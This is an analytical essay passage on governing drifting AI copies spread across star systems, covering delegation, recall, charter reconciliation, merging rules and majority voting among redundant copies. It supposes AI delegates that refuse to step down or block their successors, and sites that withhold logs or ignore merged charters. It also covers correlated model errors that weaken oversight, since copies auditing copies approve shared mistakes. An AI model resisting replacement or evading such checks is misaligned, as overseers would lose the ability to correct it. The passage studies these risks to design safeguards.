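### Old facts against wandering goals

An invented calculation illustrates how long delegation might remain worthwhile. Suppose the best policy for a site depends on local conditions that change at random, with variance s² a year, and that the loss from a policy is the square of its distance from the best one. A report takes L years to reach a centre L light-years away, and the centre's order takes another L years to come back. The order is then based on information 2L years old, so the average loss is 2L·s².

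A delegate at the site sees conditions as they are. But its goals wander too, with variance d² a year, so t years after parting from the centre it loses d²·t. Delegation is better as long as

t < 2L·s²/d².

For a site 1,000 light-years from the centre, this gives the following limits.

| How far the delegate's goals wander | Delegation loses less for the first |
|---|---|
| Twice as far as conditions (d = 2s) | 500 years |
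| As far as conditions (d = s) | 2,000 years |
| A tenth as far (d = s/10) | 200,000 years |
| A hundredth as far (d = s/100) | 20 million years |

Because the formula squares both rates, a delegate whose goals drift a tenth as fast can govern for a hundred times as long. The limit also grows with distance. When d equals s, a delegate 10 light-years from the centre should hold power for only 20 years, because orders from the centre are still fairly recent when they arrive.

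The calculation assumes that the centre's own goals don't change. If they drift from the founding goals as fast as the delegate's do, an order reflects that drift as well as outdated facts. The order includes the centre's drift only up to the moment it was sent, L years before it arrives, so it loses 2L·s² + d²·(t − L). Delegation is then better whenever d² is less than 2s², however much time has passed, and this includes the case where d equals s. The centre could still argue that its orders keep the copies in agreement with one another, though no longer with the founders.

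Real conditions may not wander without limit. If a mature colony only fluctuates around an average, old information about it eventually stops becoming less accurate, but drift can continue. That would shorten the period in which delegation is better.

### What the record of empires shows

When a royal order did not fit local conditions, officials in Spanish America could reply *obedezco pero no cumplo*, "I obey but I do not carry out". An official who used this formula acknowledged the Crown's authority, suspended the order and wrote back to explain why. In the terms used above, his delegated scope was narrow, since he could delay a law but not write a new one. A similar power would suit a copy that receives an order based on facts it knows to be out of date. It would have to be limited to such cases, because officials can also use a formula like this to avoid orders they dislike.

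The East India Company, which governed British India until 1858, gave its distant officials far more freedom, and some of them used it to make war. Anderson (2022), in *Push and Pull on the Periphery*, calls the result "inadvertent expansion", in which people on an empire's periphery take territory without authority from the capital. Anderson's book *Inadvertent Expansion* includes the Maratha Empire in 1818, Sind in 1843 and the Punjab in 1849 among its cases. Such a delegate may also become hard to control because of the power it accumulates. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), which compares the East India Companies with today's space firms, argues that companies at a frontier can gain concentrated market power and exploit legal ambiguity.

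Britain later built a telegraph network that Headrick, a historian of technology, describes as a means of communicating with and controlling its colonies. To test whether the telegraph made a difference, Anderson collected cases from 1816 to 2014 in which a great power took inhabited or claimed territory by coercion, and looked for evidence of who had ordered each one. Of the 251 cases he could classify, 55, or 22 per cent, were unauthorised. The share was 8 per cent where the territory had a telegraph station at the time and 38 per cent where it had none.

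The telegraph spread over time and reached nearby places first, so part of this gap could reflect the date or the distance. Anderson therefore controlled for both, along with geopolitical risk, war, the strength of the state's institutions, its type of government and its relative power. Unauthorised expansion was still about 23 percentage points less likely where there was a telegraph station. Distance had no significant effect in the same analysis, which suggests that slow communication mattered more than distance.

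The study covers only expansions that succeeded, because attempts that a capital quietly rejected seldom left a clear record. Anderson warns that this may bias the results. Access to the telegraph did not alone determine whether an expansion was authorised, since ten of the unauthorised cases happened in places that had it, and capitals ordered 75 expansions into places that did not. The evidence also covers only one kind of disobedience, the seizure of territory, and shows little about how governors used their discretion in ordinary business.

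The Zulu War shows how distant officials could defy their government. *The Agency Problem of Empire*, an unpublished draft by Hill, recounts how Sir Bartle Frere, the governor of the Cape, and his colleague Theophilus Shepstone sent London false reports in 1878 that the Zulu king was about to attack the colony of Natal. The war began in January 1879, killed thousands and cost the British government £4.9 million. The government recalled both men only after the war was over. Hill notes that in many other cases it promoted officials whose insubordination had succeeded, which is unlikely to have discouraged others from doing the same.

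Kevin Kohler puts the longest delay that past empires managed at three months. A blog post, *Planetary Unity and Galactic Empires*, gives a similar maximum of about 110 days' journey from the capital. Neither figure marks a point at which empires regularly broke up. By the nineteenth century a ship could reach almost any coast within a few months, so empires of that period had little chance to test a longer delay. Forethought, which cites Kohler's figure, says it is unclear how quickly cohesion weakens as delays grow.

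Even as a record, three months looks too low. Spain held the Philippines for more than three centuries, and for most of that time letters from Manila to Madrid went through Mexico and could take a year or more. Madrid's control over Manila was arguably loose, so the limit depends on how much control counts as holding together.

The estimate is even less informative about copies that begin identical. Delay weakened empires partly because orders went out of date, which would also happen to copies. But it also gave officials time to pursue their own ambitions unobserved, and copies might have no such ambitions. A single maximum does not separate the two effects, so the estimate cannot be scaled up to a limit for copies.

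### Recall that arrives too late

Suppose the delegate at the edge decides in year 0 to permit a launch that the old charter forbade. The centre hears of it in year 1,000 and orders a recall, which reaches the edge in year 2,000. If the new probes and their colonies spread outward at half the speed of light, their frontier is by then 1,000 light-years beyond the old edge. The recall catches up with the frontier in year 4,000, 2,000 light-years beyond the old edge.

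Ratification comes too late in the same way. By the time the centre first considers the launch, the colonies have existed for centuries, and refusing to ratify it would mean dismantling them. The capitals in Anderson's data faced a milder version of this choice whenever an agent presented them with territory already taken. But if a delegate has let its colony delete a class of digital minds, a later refusal cannot bring them back. A charter could exclude irreversible acts from the delegate's authority, though it would then need another way to decide on urgent ones.

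A delegate's authority could expire on a fixed date, which would partly replace recall because no message would be needed to end it. The Space Review suggests that embargoes in space might similarly rely on access keys that expire, since nobody could send a naval patrol in time. But a delegate whose values have drifted may refuse to step down, and if each copy had overwhelming power over its colony, as Forethought proposes, nobody there could force it to.

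The centre could also replace its delegates regularly. A copy in transit as a signal is not running, so its goals cannot drift on the way. If a new delegate arrives and takes over every 200 years, the one in office never loses more than 200·d² in the calculation above, while an order from the centre loses 2,000·s². If d equals s and the centre's goals hold steady, the delegate's maximum loss is a tenth of the order's. The weak point is the handover, because the old delegate controls the machines on which its successor would run, and if it has drifted it may sincerely believe that the successor is wrong. But a site that installs every delegate it receives could install a forged one.

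Delegates are also likely to appoint delegates, because one copy cannot supervise a region 100 light-years in radius without help, and its appointees will need helpers of their own. The centre may not hear of some of them until centuries after they take office, and recalling the original delegate does not by itself remove them. The old legal maxim that a delegate may not delegate would be hard to follow across a whole region. A more practical rule is that nobody may grant wider powers than they hold, or grant them for longer than their own term. If everyone complies, all the appointments end by the time the first delegate's term does.

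A single seat avoids long chains, but it decides for distant sites using outdated information, and anyone who captures it can change the goals of every copy. A warning cannot overtake a hostile amendment already travelling at the speed of light. If the seat's neighbours notice the capture after 50 years, their warning will reach the other sites about 50 years after the amendment.

If every site waited a century before applying each new amendment, a warning of capture would arrive in time, and the wait would add only a tenth to the amendment's journey from the centre to the edge. This protects only against a capture that somebody notices quickly. The charter would also have to specify whose warnings count, because otherwise a hostile neighbour could stop every amendment with false alarms.

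### Whether copies would be more faithful than governors

Much of the colonial evidence concerns people who had something to gain from disobeying. According to Hill, the Hudson's Bay Company worried that its agents would keep the best furs and trade them for themselves. It tried to prevent this with high salaries, oaths, forfeitable bonds and cargo inspections. It also hired people with a common background, and eventually almost all its staff came from Orkney. Copies have no private trade and no career to advance, and they have far more in common than any group of Orkneymen. A defender of delegation can fairly argue that Frere's false reports and the fur traders' side deals are weak evidence of how copies would behave.

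The calculation above can include this difference. If a colonial governor's aims differ from the capital's by a fixed gap b on the day he sails, his loss is b² + d²·t. A copy starts with b equal to zero, which is a real advantage, but over a long enough time the second term dominates and the copies must be extraordinarily steady. For a delegate 1,000 light-years away to remain better than orders from a steady centre for a million years, d² must be below one five-hundredth of s². For a billion years, it must be below one five-hundred-thousandth. Error correction might keep the stored text that stable, but it may not do the same for how a copy interprets the text.

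Identical copies may also fail together. Forethought warns that a bug shared by all its nightwatchmen would be disastrous, but that varying their designs would make it more likely that at least one is flawed. A shared flaw undermines the centre's oversight of a delegate, because the centre may ratify a mistake for the same reason the delegate made it. This was less of a risk with colonial ministers, who were different people from the governors whose reports they read.

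Two regional delegates can end up with different charters even if neither drifts, disobeys or misunderstands anything. Suppose each amends its charter to fit local conditions. If those conditions wander independently with variance s² a year, the expected squared gap between the charters after T years is 2T·s².

Letting regional delegates change only the means, and not the stated goals, would avoid much of this while still allowing them to adapt to their surroundings. But some local discoveries bear on the goals themselves. For example, only one of two regions may have met simple digital minds. The two delegates would have to exchange evidence to settle whether the charter should protect those minds, and by the time it arrived, each region would have lived under its own answer for centuries.

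## Scheduled reconciliations: comparing and merging charters at fixed dates

The copies could let their charters diverge for a while and then hold a *reconciliation*, a pre-arranged exchange in which they compare charters and settle on one text. Between reconciliations, each site can act on what it learns without waiting for a vote, and the resulting differences last only until the next exchange.

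The founders would have to fix the calendar before the first probe leaves, because agreeing on one later could take thousands of years. Suppose they let each site amend its charter provisionally and schedule a reconciliation for year 10,000. In the 1,000-light-year ball, the reconciliation could run as follows.

1. From its founding onwards, each site logs every change it makes to its charter, together with the reasons and the evidence.
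2. In year 10,000, the cut-off date, every site sends its log to all the others.
3. By year 12,000 every log has reached every site. Each copy compares the logged versions with the last text they all shared, which on the first occasion is the founding charter.
4. Each copy applies the same merging rule to the same logs, so all of them arrive at the same new text.
5. All the sites adopt that text on a set date, in year 12,000 or later.

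The reasons in the log help the copies tell learning from drift. If a site extended protection to simple digital minds because of an experiment, the others can repeat the experiment. They have more reason to suspect drift if a change came with no evidence, or with evidence that doesn't support it.

### Keeping a common date

Observers who move relative to one another disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so "year 12,000" needs a definition. The charter can define it by naming a single frame of reference, such as the one in which the founding star was at rest when the probes left. Each copy then converts its own clock readings to time in that frame.

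The largest correction comes from the voyage. A probe that travels 1,000 light-years at half the speed of light takes 2,000 years on the founders' calendar, but its clock advances by only 1,732 years, so the copy adds 268 years on arrival. After that, a clock loses less than three minutes in a thousand years at 30 kilometres per second, a plausible relative speed for two stars in the same part of the galaxy. The choice of reference frame matters more, because two copies 1,000 light-years apart could disagree about the date by five weeks if each used the frame of its own star.

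The centre could also broadcast the date, and a site that knew its distance would add the signal's travel time. A margin of a few years before each adoption date would cover any likely error and add little to a process that takes two millennia.

### What one exchange costs

Sending the logs directly takes up to 2,000 years, because the farthest sites are 2,000 light-years apart. Collecting the logs at the centre and sending back a merged text takes just as long, at 1,000 years each way.

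With direct exchange, no site has to trust the centre, but one lost log can cause a split. If a log reaches only half of the sites, those that have it will compute one text and the rest will compute another, even though all followed the rule. The sites could first exchange lists of the logs they received, but that would take up to another 2,000 years, and the lists might go missing too. The centre can avoid this problem by deciding which logs count, but this gives it some of the power of a single seat, since it can change the result by leaving a log out.

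Neither figure includes time for bargaining. If the logs show a conflict that the merging rule cannot settle, each round of proposals and answers can add as much as 2,000 years. Sending envoys to the centre would avoid these extra rounds, but the envoys would have to rely on old instructions.

The sites keep learning during the exchange. Freezing their charters until it ends would leave them unable to correct anything for 2,000 years, but if they keep amending, the merged text is out of date when they adopt it. In the earlier calculation for two regional delegates, the expected squared gap between their charters after T years was 2T·s², where s² measures how fast local conditions change. Suppose a merger removes every difference up to the cut-off, and each region then reapplies the changes it has made since.

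| Time between cut-off dates | Gap just after adopting a merged text | Gap just before adopting the next |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 4,000·s² | 5,000·s² |
| 2,000 years | 4,000·s² | 8,000·s² |
| 10,000 years | 4,000·s² | 24,000·s² |

No calendar can bring the gap below 4,000·s², the amount that builds up during the exchange. If each reconciliation must start from the result of the previous one, the cut-offs must be at least 2,000 years apart. The 500-year calendar is possible only if exchanges overlap, and a site would then have to send three more logs before it learned the result of the first.

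### Merging a single number

The merging rule affects what sites have reason to report. Suppose the charter contains one number between 0 and 1, the weight a copy must give to a simple digital mind's suffering relative to a human's. The founders set it at 0.5. Site A now thinks it should be 0.6, while site B still favours 0.5.

Programmers who have edited the same file separately often combine their work with a *three-way merge*. The software compares both new versions with the version they started from. If only one person has changed a line, it accepts the change. If both have changed it in different ways, somebody has to choose. This works well for programmers, because leaving a line alone usually means having no opinion about it, and somebody can test the result. But a site that leaves a clause alone may have considered it and decided to keep it. Under a three-way merge, site A's 0.6 becomes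 the rule everywhere, even if 999 other sites had kept 0.5. To object, site B would have to create a conflict by making a token edit, such as changing 0.5 to 0.499.

Averaging gives every site some influence, but it rewards exaggeration. Suppose site A wants 0.6 and site B wants 0.5. If both report honestly, the average is 0.55. If A reports 0.7 instead, the average is 0.6, exactly what it wants. B can respond by reporting less than 0.5. If each keeps adjusting to the other, A ends up reporting 1 and B reporting 0, and the average is 0.5. By then no one can tell from the reports what either site has learned. The charter could require a site to have lived under the value it reports, so that a site that exaggerated would have to live under a value it didn't want, but a site could still change its value shortly before the cut-off.

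Using the median, the middle value when the reports are put in order, removes this temptation. Suppose three sites want 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The median is 0.5, and it stays there even if the site that wants 0.6 reports 0.7 or 1. That site can move the median only by reporting less than 0.5, which moves it further from 0.6. Two sites have no middle report, but the founding value can serve as a third.

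| Merging rule | Result if A reports 0.6 | Result if A reports 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way merge | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Median of A, B and the founding value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Including the founding value in the median makes the rule cautious. If one site wanted 0.6 and the other 0.8, the median would be 0.6, so the charter would adopt only the smaller change.

The median is safe from exaggeration only if each site has a single preferred value and likes other values less the farther they are from it. A site might instead prefer full protection or none to any half-measure. Medians cause a worse problem when values are linked, as shares of a budget are. Suppose three sites each divide a copy's enforcement budget between preventing suffering, stopping illegal launches and watching for dangerous physics. Each wants to spend 80 per cent on a different task and 10 per cent on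 each of the others. The median for every task is 10 per cent, which leaves 70 per cent of the budget unspent. Scaling the shares up to use the whole budget gives each task a third, a division that no site proposed. In other cases, such scaling can make misreporting worthwhile again.

### Merging whole sets of goals

The copies could avoid the problem of linked values by comparing whole outcomes. A *utility function* scores every possible outcome by how well it meets a site's goals. The economist John Harsanyi recommended maximising a weighted sum of such functions, which for two parties is w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. The sites would then need to agree only on the weights.

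Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows that fixed weights are a mistake when the parties have different beliefs. He looks for *Pareto optimal* policies for a machine that two players build to act for both of them. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet to an even split, and no fixed pair of weights would produce it.

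In general, once the machine has made observations o, a Pareto optimal policy maximises

w₁·P₁(o)·E₁[U₁] + w₂·P₂(o)·E₂[U₂].

Here P₁(o) is the probability that the first party assigned to those observations, given the machine's actions, and E₁[U₁] is the utility that party now expects under its own beliefs. The second party's terms are defined the same way. A party's influence therefore grows in proportion to how well it predicted what the machine would observe.

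This shift can be fast. Suppose an eastern and a western region start with equal weights, and ten events then happen, each of which the east had given a probability of 60 per cent and the west 50 per cent. The east's weight relative to the west's grows by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, giving the east 86 per cent of the total. After thirty such events, it has more than 99 per cent. The east has gained control over the charter's values by forecasting well, although accurate forecasts are weak evidence of good values. Both regions would still accept the arrangement beforehand, because each expects to be the better forecaster.

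Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from them. He calls this assumption unrealistic when one party knows that the other has seen things it has not, as copies in different star systems normally do. A copy that receives a surprising belief from another should treat it as evidence. If all the copies started with the same beliefs and trust one another's logs, exchanging the logs should make their beliefs agree again. The weights then stay fixed, and Harsanyi's sum is the right rule. Shifting weights would matter for disagreements that remain after the exchange, for instance because drift has changed how a copy judges evidence, or because the parties are settlers with different outlooks.

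The theorem also does not specify the starting weights, so even a policy that ignores one party completely can be Pareto optimal. Critch warns that parties may misreport their beliefs and goals, or exaggerate how well they would do without an agreement. A shifting bargain is also hard to keep, because a region whose share has fallen to 14 per cent may do better by leaving an agreement it was right to accept ten thousand years earlier.

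### Constitutions that scheduled their own revision

Under Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776, voters were to elect a Council of Censors every seven years. Only this council could start an amendment, and it needed a two-thirds vote to call a convention. Meader's *The Council of Censors* quotes an early complaint from Joseph Reed, later the head of the state's executive council, that seven years was too long to wait for needed changes. Reed expected either "spiritless languor" or "convulsion".

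The first council met in November 1783. The following January it approved a list of amendments, including its own abolition, by 12 votes to 9. The vote fell short of two thirds, so the council adjourned until June. By the time it voted again, the majority had lost three members and its opponents had gained four, one of them through a by-election. In September the council decided by 14 votes to 8 that there was no "absolute necessity" for a convention. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Introduction to Ratification in Pennsylvania* (2023) attributes the new majority to a series of fortuitous events.

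Pennsylvania never elected a second council. In 1789, a year before one was due, the state assembly called a convention without the council, partly because the council's procedure was too slow. The 1790 constitution left the council out.

Vermont copied the institution in 1777 and kept it until 1870. Voters statewide elected the thirteen censors, but the conventions that judged their proposals normally had one delegate from each town. The Vermont State Archives' *The Amendment Process* traces much of the conflict between the two bodies to this difference. Meader reports that the censors first proposed a state senate in 1792 and that a convention accepted it only in 1836, by 116 votes to 113. Regular meetings let the censors renew the proposal over those 44 years, but did not make the conventions more willing to accept it.

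Vermont's convention of 1870 abolished the council and allowed the legislature to propose amendments once every ten years. In 1965, federal courts ordered the state to elect its house by population. The legislature obeyed, but the state constitution still required representation by town, and under the ten-year schedule nobody could propose changing it until 1970. According to the Vermont State Archives, the house was in technical violation of the constitution until voters approved the change in 1974. On the same day, they cut the interval between proposals from ten years to four.

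Fourteen American states ask voters at fixed intervals whether to hold a constitutional convention, according to Ballotpedia's *Constitutional convention referral*. The last vote that led to one was in Rhode Island in 1984, and the convention put 14 amendments on the ballot two years later. Michigan asks every 16 years, and its voters said no in 1978, 1994, 2010 and November 2026. WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026) reported about three quarters against in an early count of the latest vote.

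Voters may refuse a convention because they are content with what they have or prefer to change one clause at a time, so these refusals do not prove that the calendars are useless. When Alaskans voted no in 2022, opponents of a convention argued that the ordinary amendment procedure was more targeted, as Associated Press' *Alaska voters reject constitutional convention* reported. Copies in different star systems might not have an ordinary amendment procedure to use instead.

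Officials can also ignore a date set in a constitution. Oklahoma's constitution required its legislature to ask voters in 1990 whether to call a convention, but concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present* records that the legislature refused. In 1994 voters rejected a proposal to remove the requirement, and the legislature still did not hold the vote. A copy light-years from the nearest other site could ignore a deadline far more easily than a legislature with courts and newspapers close by.

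### Sites that stay away

Pennsylvania's council reversed itself largely because its membership had changed. Attendance could distort a reconciliation between stars even more, because the sites that have changed most have the least reason to take part. A site whose charter still resembles the others gives up little by merging. But a site that has come to weight the suffering of simple digital minds at 0.9, and expects a median near 0.5, would have to give that suffering little more than half the weight it thinks right. It therefore has a strong reason to send no log. The logs that do arrive will then come mostly from sites that have changed little, and the merged text will seem to have more support than it does.

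A site can also send an honest log and then ignore the merged charter. Forethought describes a similar problem in trade between galaxies. Earl, on Earth, agrees to spend resources on something that Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, values, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep spending resources for two million years before he finds out. Within the 1,000-light-year ball, a site that never adopted the merged charter could go undetected for up to 2,000 years.

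When no log arrives, the other sites cannot tell whether the missing site disagrees with them, has been destroyed, or sent a message that got lost. A regular signed signal containing only the date would help, because a site that keeps sending it but withholds its log is probably refusing to take part. However, a dissenting site could also stop sending the signal.

The charter has to specify how to treat a missing log, and every option has a drawback. If silence counts as support for the old text, a dead site counts as a permanent vote against change. If the other sites ignore a silent one, anyone who can jam its messages can remove its influence. If a reconciliation needs a minimum attendance, a boycott can stop it. Opponents of Pennsylvania's constitution did this in 1776, when some of those elected to the assembly stayed away and prevented a quorum, according to the Center for the Study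 of the American Constitution.

In Alastair Reynolds's novel *House of Suns* (2008), clones of a single founder travel separately around the galaxy and gather about every 200,000 years to share their memories. Two of them are late to one reunion and so escape an ambush that kills most of the others. The story suggests that it is dangerous to gather everyone at a known place and date. Copies of an AI that exchanged logs by signal would avoid most of that danger, though a single centre handling all the logs would still be an obvious target. The clones also share their experiences rather than only their conclusions, and copies that did the same might interpret a merged charter more consistently.

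Sites would have more reason to take part in each reconciliation if some resources were withheld until then. The space-governance supplement to *AI 2040* reportedly suggests allocating cosmic resources in stages, with 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium and so on. The plan concerns property, but a charter could similarly reserve later shares for sites that had sent a log and adopted the last merged text. Somebody would still have to stop the other sites from taking the resources anyway. If each site's copy had that job, the reward would work only where the copy was still loyal enough to withhold it.

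### How rare the meetings can be

A defender of long intervals can reply that the copies' basic values should change slowly, so the copies don't need to reconcile often. Reconciling rarely also gives hostile groups fewer chances to capture the charter. If we assume, for illustration, that each reconciliation has a 1 in 1,000 risk of capture, holding one every 2,000 years gives a total risk of 39 per cent over a million years, and holding one every 10,000 years reduces it to under 10 per cent.

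This reply works well when the only problem is slow drift, but a discovery can make a clause unacceptable within a year. A 1784 pamphlet summarised by Meader made a similar complaint about Pennsylvania's seven-year schedule. It argued that the schedule would disturb the people needlessly if they were happy and make them wait too long if they were unhappy.

The harm from waiting depends on what a site may change alone. Suppose a site proves, just after the cut-off in year 10,000, that simple digital minds can suffer, and the news reaches every other site within 2,000 years. If the charter allows provisional amendments on this subject, each site can start protecting those minds as soon as it has checked the proof, and the next reconciliation only has to make the wording uniform. If the charter reserves the subject for reconciliations and the next cut-off is in year 20,000, the protection begins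 in year 22,000. Most sites would then have spent more than 10,000 years enforcing a clause they knew to be wrong. Vermont's legislature might have had to do the same for several years if no court had intervened.

An expanding civilisation could not reconcile its charters at regular intervals. If the frontier advances at half the speed of light, a log sent from one edge in year T reaches the opposite edge in year 3T. If every site must have the result before the next cut-off, each date has to be at least three times as late as the one before. A calendar that began in year 1,000 would continue in years 3,000, 9,000, 27,000 and 81,000, giving five reconciliations in the first hundred thousand years. The early dates would be fairly close together, when the founders' mistakes are most likely to be discovered, but the fourth and fifth would be 54,000 years apart.

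## Majority checks among redundant copies

If a site's charter changes by accident or under attack, the next reconciliation may be thousands of years away. A *majority check* can expose the change much sooner. Redundant copies compare their charters and treat the version most of them hold as correct. This works extremely well against random damage to stored text, but it works against mistakes of judgement only to the extent that the copies make different mistakes.

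### From bits to minds

The simplest majority check protects a single bit, a stored 0 or 1. Suppose a machine stores every bit of the charter five times and once a day resets all five copies to the value that most of them have. If one or two flip, the reset repairs them. The reset picks the wrong value only if three or more flip on the same day. Without regular resets, flips would accumulate until most of the copies were wrong.

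Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of how much redundancy a petabyte of data, about 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, would need to last a billion years. It assumes ordinary computer memory, in which each bit has about a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping per day. With five copies of each bit, the majority becomes wrong if three copies flip on the same day, which has a probability of 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, or about 3 × 10⁻³². Across the whole petabyte, there are about 3 × 10²⁷ chances for this to happen in a billion years, so the risk of even one wrong bit is roughly 1 in 10,000. With only three copies of each bit, the same calculation gives about two million wrong bits.

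An earthquake can destroy a whole machine at once, so the scheme also includes five archives in different places. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost on any day, and its owners replace it within a day, the chance of losing all five together at some point in a billion years is about 0.04 per cent. The whole scheme needs 25 petabytes of storage to protect one petabyte of data, which is modest for something as important as a charter. More efficient codes need much less.

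A copy also has to compute without errors. Finnveden and colleagues cite a method from John von Neumann's 1952 work, in which engineers split a computation into steps, run each step on several pieces of hardware, and pass the most common result to the next step. With three pieces of hardware, this is called triple modular redundancy. The redundancy needed to keep the risk of error constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so squaring the length of a computation doubles the redundancy it needs.

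Finnveden and colleagues suggest using the same principle for judgements. Many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds would each decide a question independently, and the institution would follow the majority. Suppose nine copies independently examine the evidence on whether simple digital minds can suffer, and seven conclude that they can. The site then protects those minds. If the two dissenters had drifted at random, the vote prevents their drift from changing the decision.

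Minds can also be reset to a tested earlier state, but they then lose what they have learned since then. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore use frequent resets for tasks that need little memory. For other tasks, systems that have learned less, and so have had less chance to drift, would supervise the more experienced ones. The supervisors might not be able to judge every decision, but they could stop a catastrophic one. Finnveden and colleagues add that some of these methods would raise severe ethical problems if AI systems have moral status.

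### What a shared flaw does to the arithmetic

Suppose each copy has a probability p of answering a question wrongly, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong when at least two of them are, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. Voting helps only when each copy is wrong less than half the time, because copies that are usually wrong outvote the ones that are right.

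In this example, the copies also share a flaw that leads them all to the same wrong answer with probability 0.001. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

| Copies voting | Wrong decisions per million, independent errors only | Wrong decisions per million, with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,990 |
| 3 | 298 | 1,298 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 1,000 |

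Adding copies cannot bring the last column below 1,000. With five copies, the shared flaw already accounts for 99 per cent of the risk, so halving the risk from that flaw would reduce the total far more than adding a million copies.

Finnveden and colleagues think it fair to assume that small hardware faults are independent, since whatever flips a bit in one machine is unlikely to flip the same bit in four others. They do not extend the assumption to larger events, such as a meteor that hits a computer and damages all its bits together. Judgements by copies of one AI look more like the meteor case because the copies started with the same goals and ways of reasoning.

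### Evidence that separate minds make the same mistakes

Engineers once hoped that programs written separately would fail independently, so that a vote among them would hide each one's faults. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

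Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. Given their individual failure rates, about 126 such inputs would be expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers.

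About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may catch mistakes peculiar to one programmer but miss misconceptions that many people share. If the same is true of AI, thorough testing before launch would make each copy more reliable, but most of the remaining errors would be ones that a vote cannot catch.

The experiment used students and one small program, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of voting among programs attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

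Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than necessary.

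Voting still reduced failures considerably. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and found that a group failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times because at least two of its members were wrong on the same inputs.

Voting seems to help less when all the voters come from one model, which is closer to the situation of identical copies. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems. Votes among three programs achieved 43 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and votes among five achieved 44 per cent. When all the programs came from the same model, the figures fell to 27 and 24 per cent.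 Failures also coincided more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest the problem allowed. The questions that copies put to a vote are likely to be unusual too, because they would settle ordinary ones without a vote.

Programming errors differ from errors about what a charter means, but language models also share mistakes on general questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined cases where two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models on one set of questions, the two gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. Among 349 models on another set, the figures were 42 per cent and about 13 per cent. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

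Some of this agreement may arise because the questions have wrong answers that tempt everyone. Moral questions can have them too, so the copies could still agree on a mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. If c is how often two models agree and e is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, their score is

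(c − e)/(1 − e).

Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity between models is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. Across 130 models, the score rose with capability. Goel and colleagues also used nine models as judges of other models' answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. A copy that audits another copy may likewise approve errors it would have made.

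These studies used models much weaker than an AI that could run a star system. More capable copies would presumably make fewer mistakes, but if the trend continued, a larger share of those mistakes would be common to all of them.

The founders could not settle the matter by testing, either. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argue that experiments cannot establish independence for systems that must be extremely reliable. Suppose two programs each fail once in a million runs. If they are independent, they fail together once in a trillion runs. Even if the true rate were a thousand times higher, testers would need about a billion runs to see one joint failure. No test before launch could come close to confirming Forethought's target of well under one expected failure.

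### One design or several

Varying the copies' designs should make their errors less alike, but Forethought warns that it also raises the risk of a flawed design. Whether the benefit outweighs that risk depends on where the founders put each design.

| Arrangement | Chance that a flaw controls at least one site | Chance that flaws control every site |
|---|---|---|
| One design at every site | 1% | 1% |
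| Five designs, each in sole charge of a fifth of the sites | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| All five designs at every site, deciding by majority | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Giving each design its own sites protects against losing everything to one bug, but makes it almost five times as likely that some site goes rogue. This arrangement would be the worst of the three if one site could trigger a catastrophe that spreads at the speed of light. Putting all five designs at every site protects well against both risks, provided that no design can act without the others.

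The last row is too optimistic because it assumes the designs' flaws are independent. If five designs captured only 44 per cent of the possible gain, as the mixed groups of five did in the tests by Nogueira and colleagues, the risk would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 180. Different designs may also interpret the charter differently even when none is flawed, which would give the copies more disputes to settle.

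### Copies that lie

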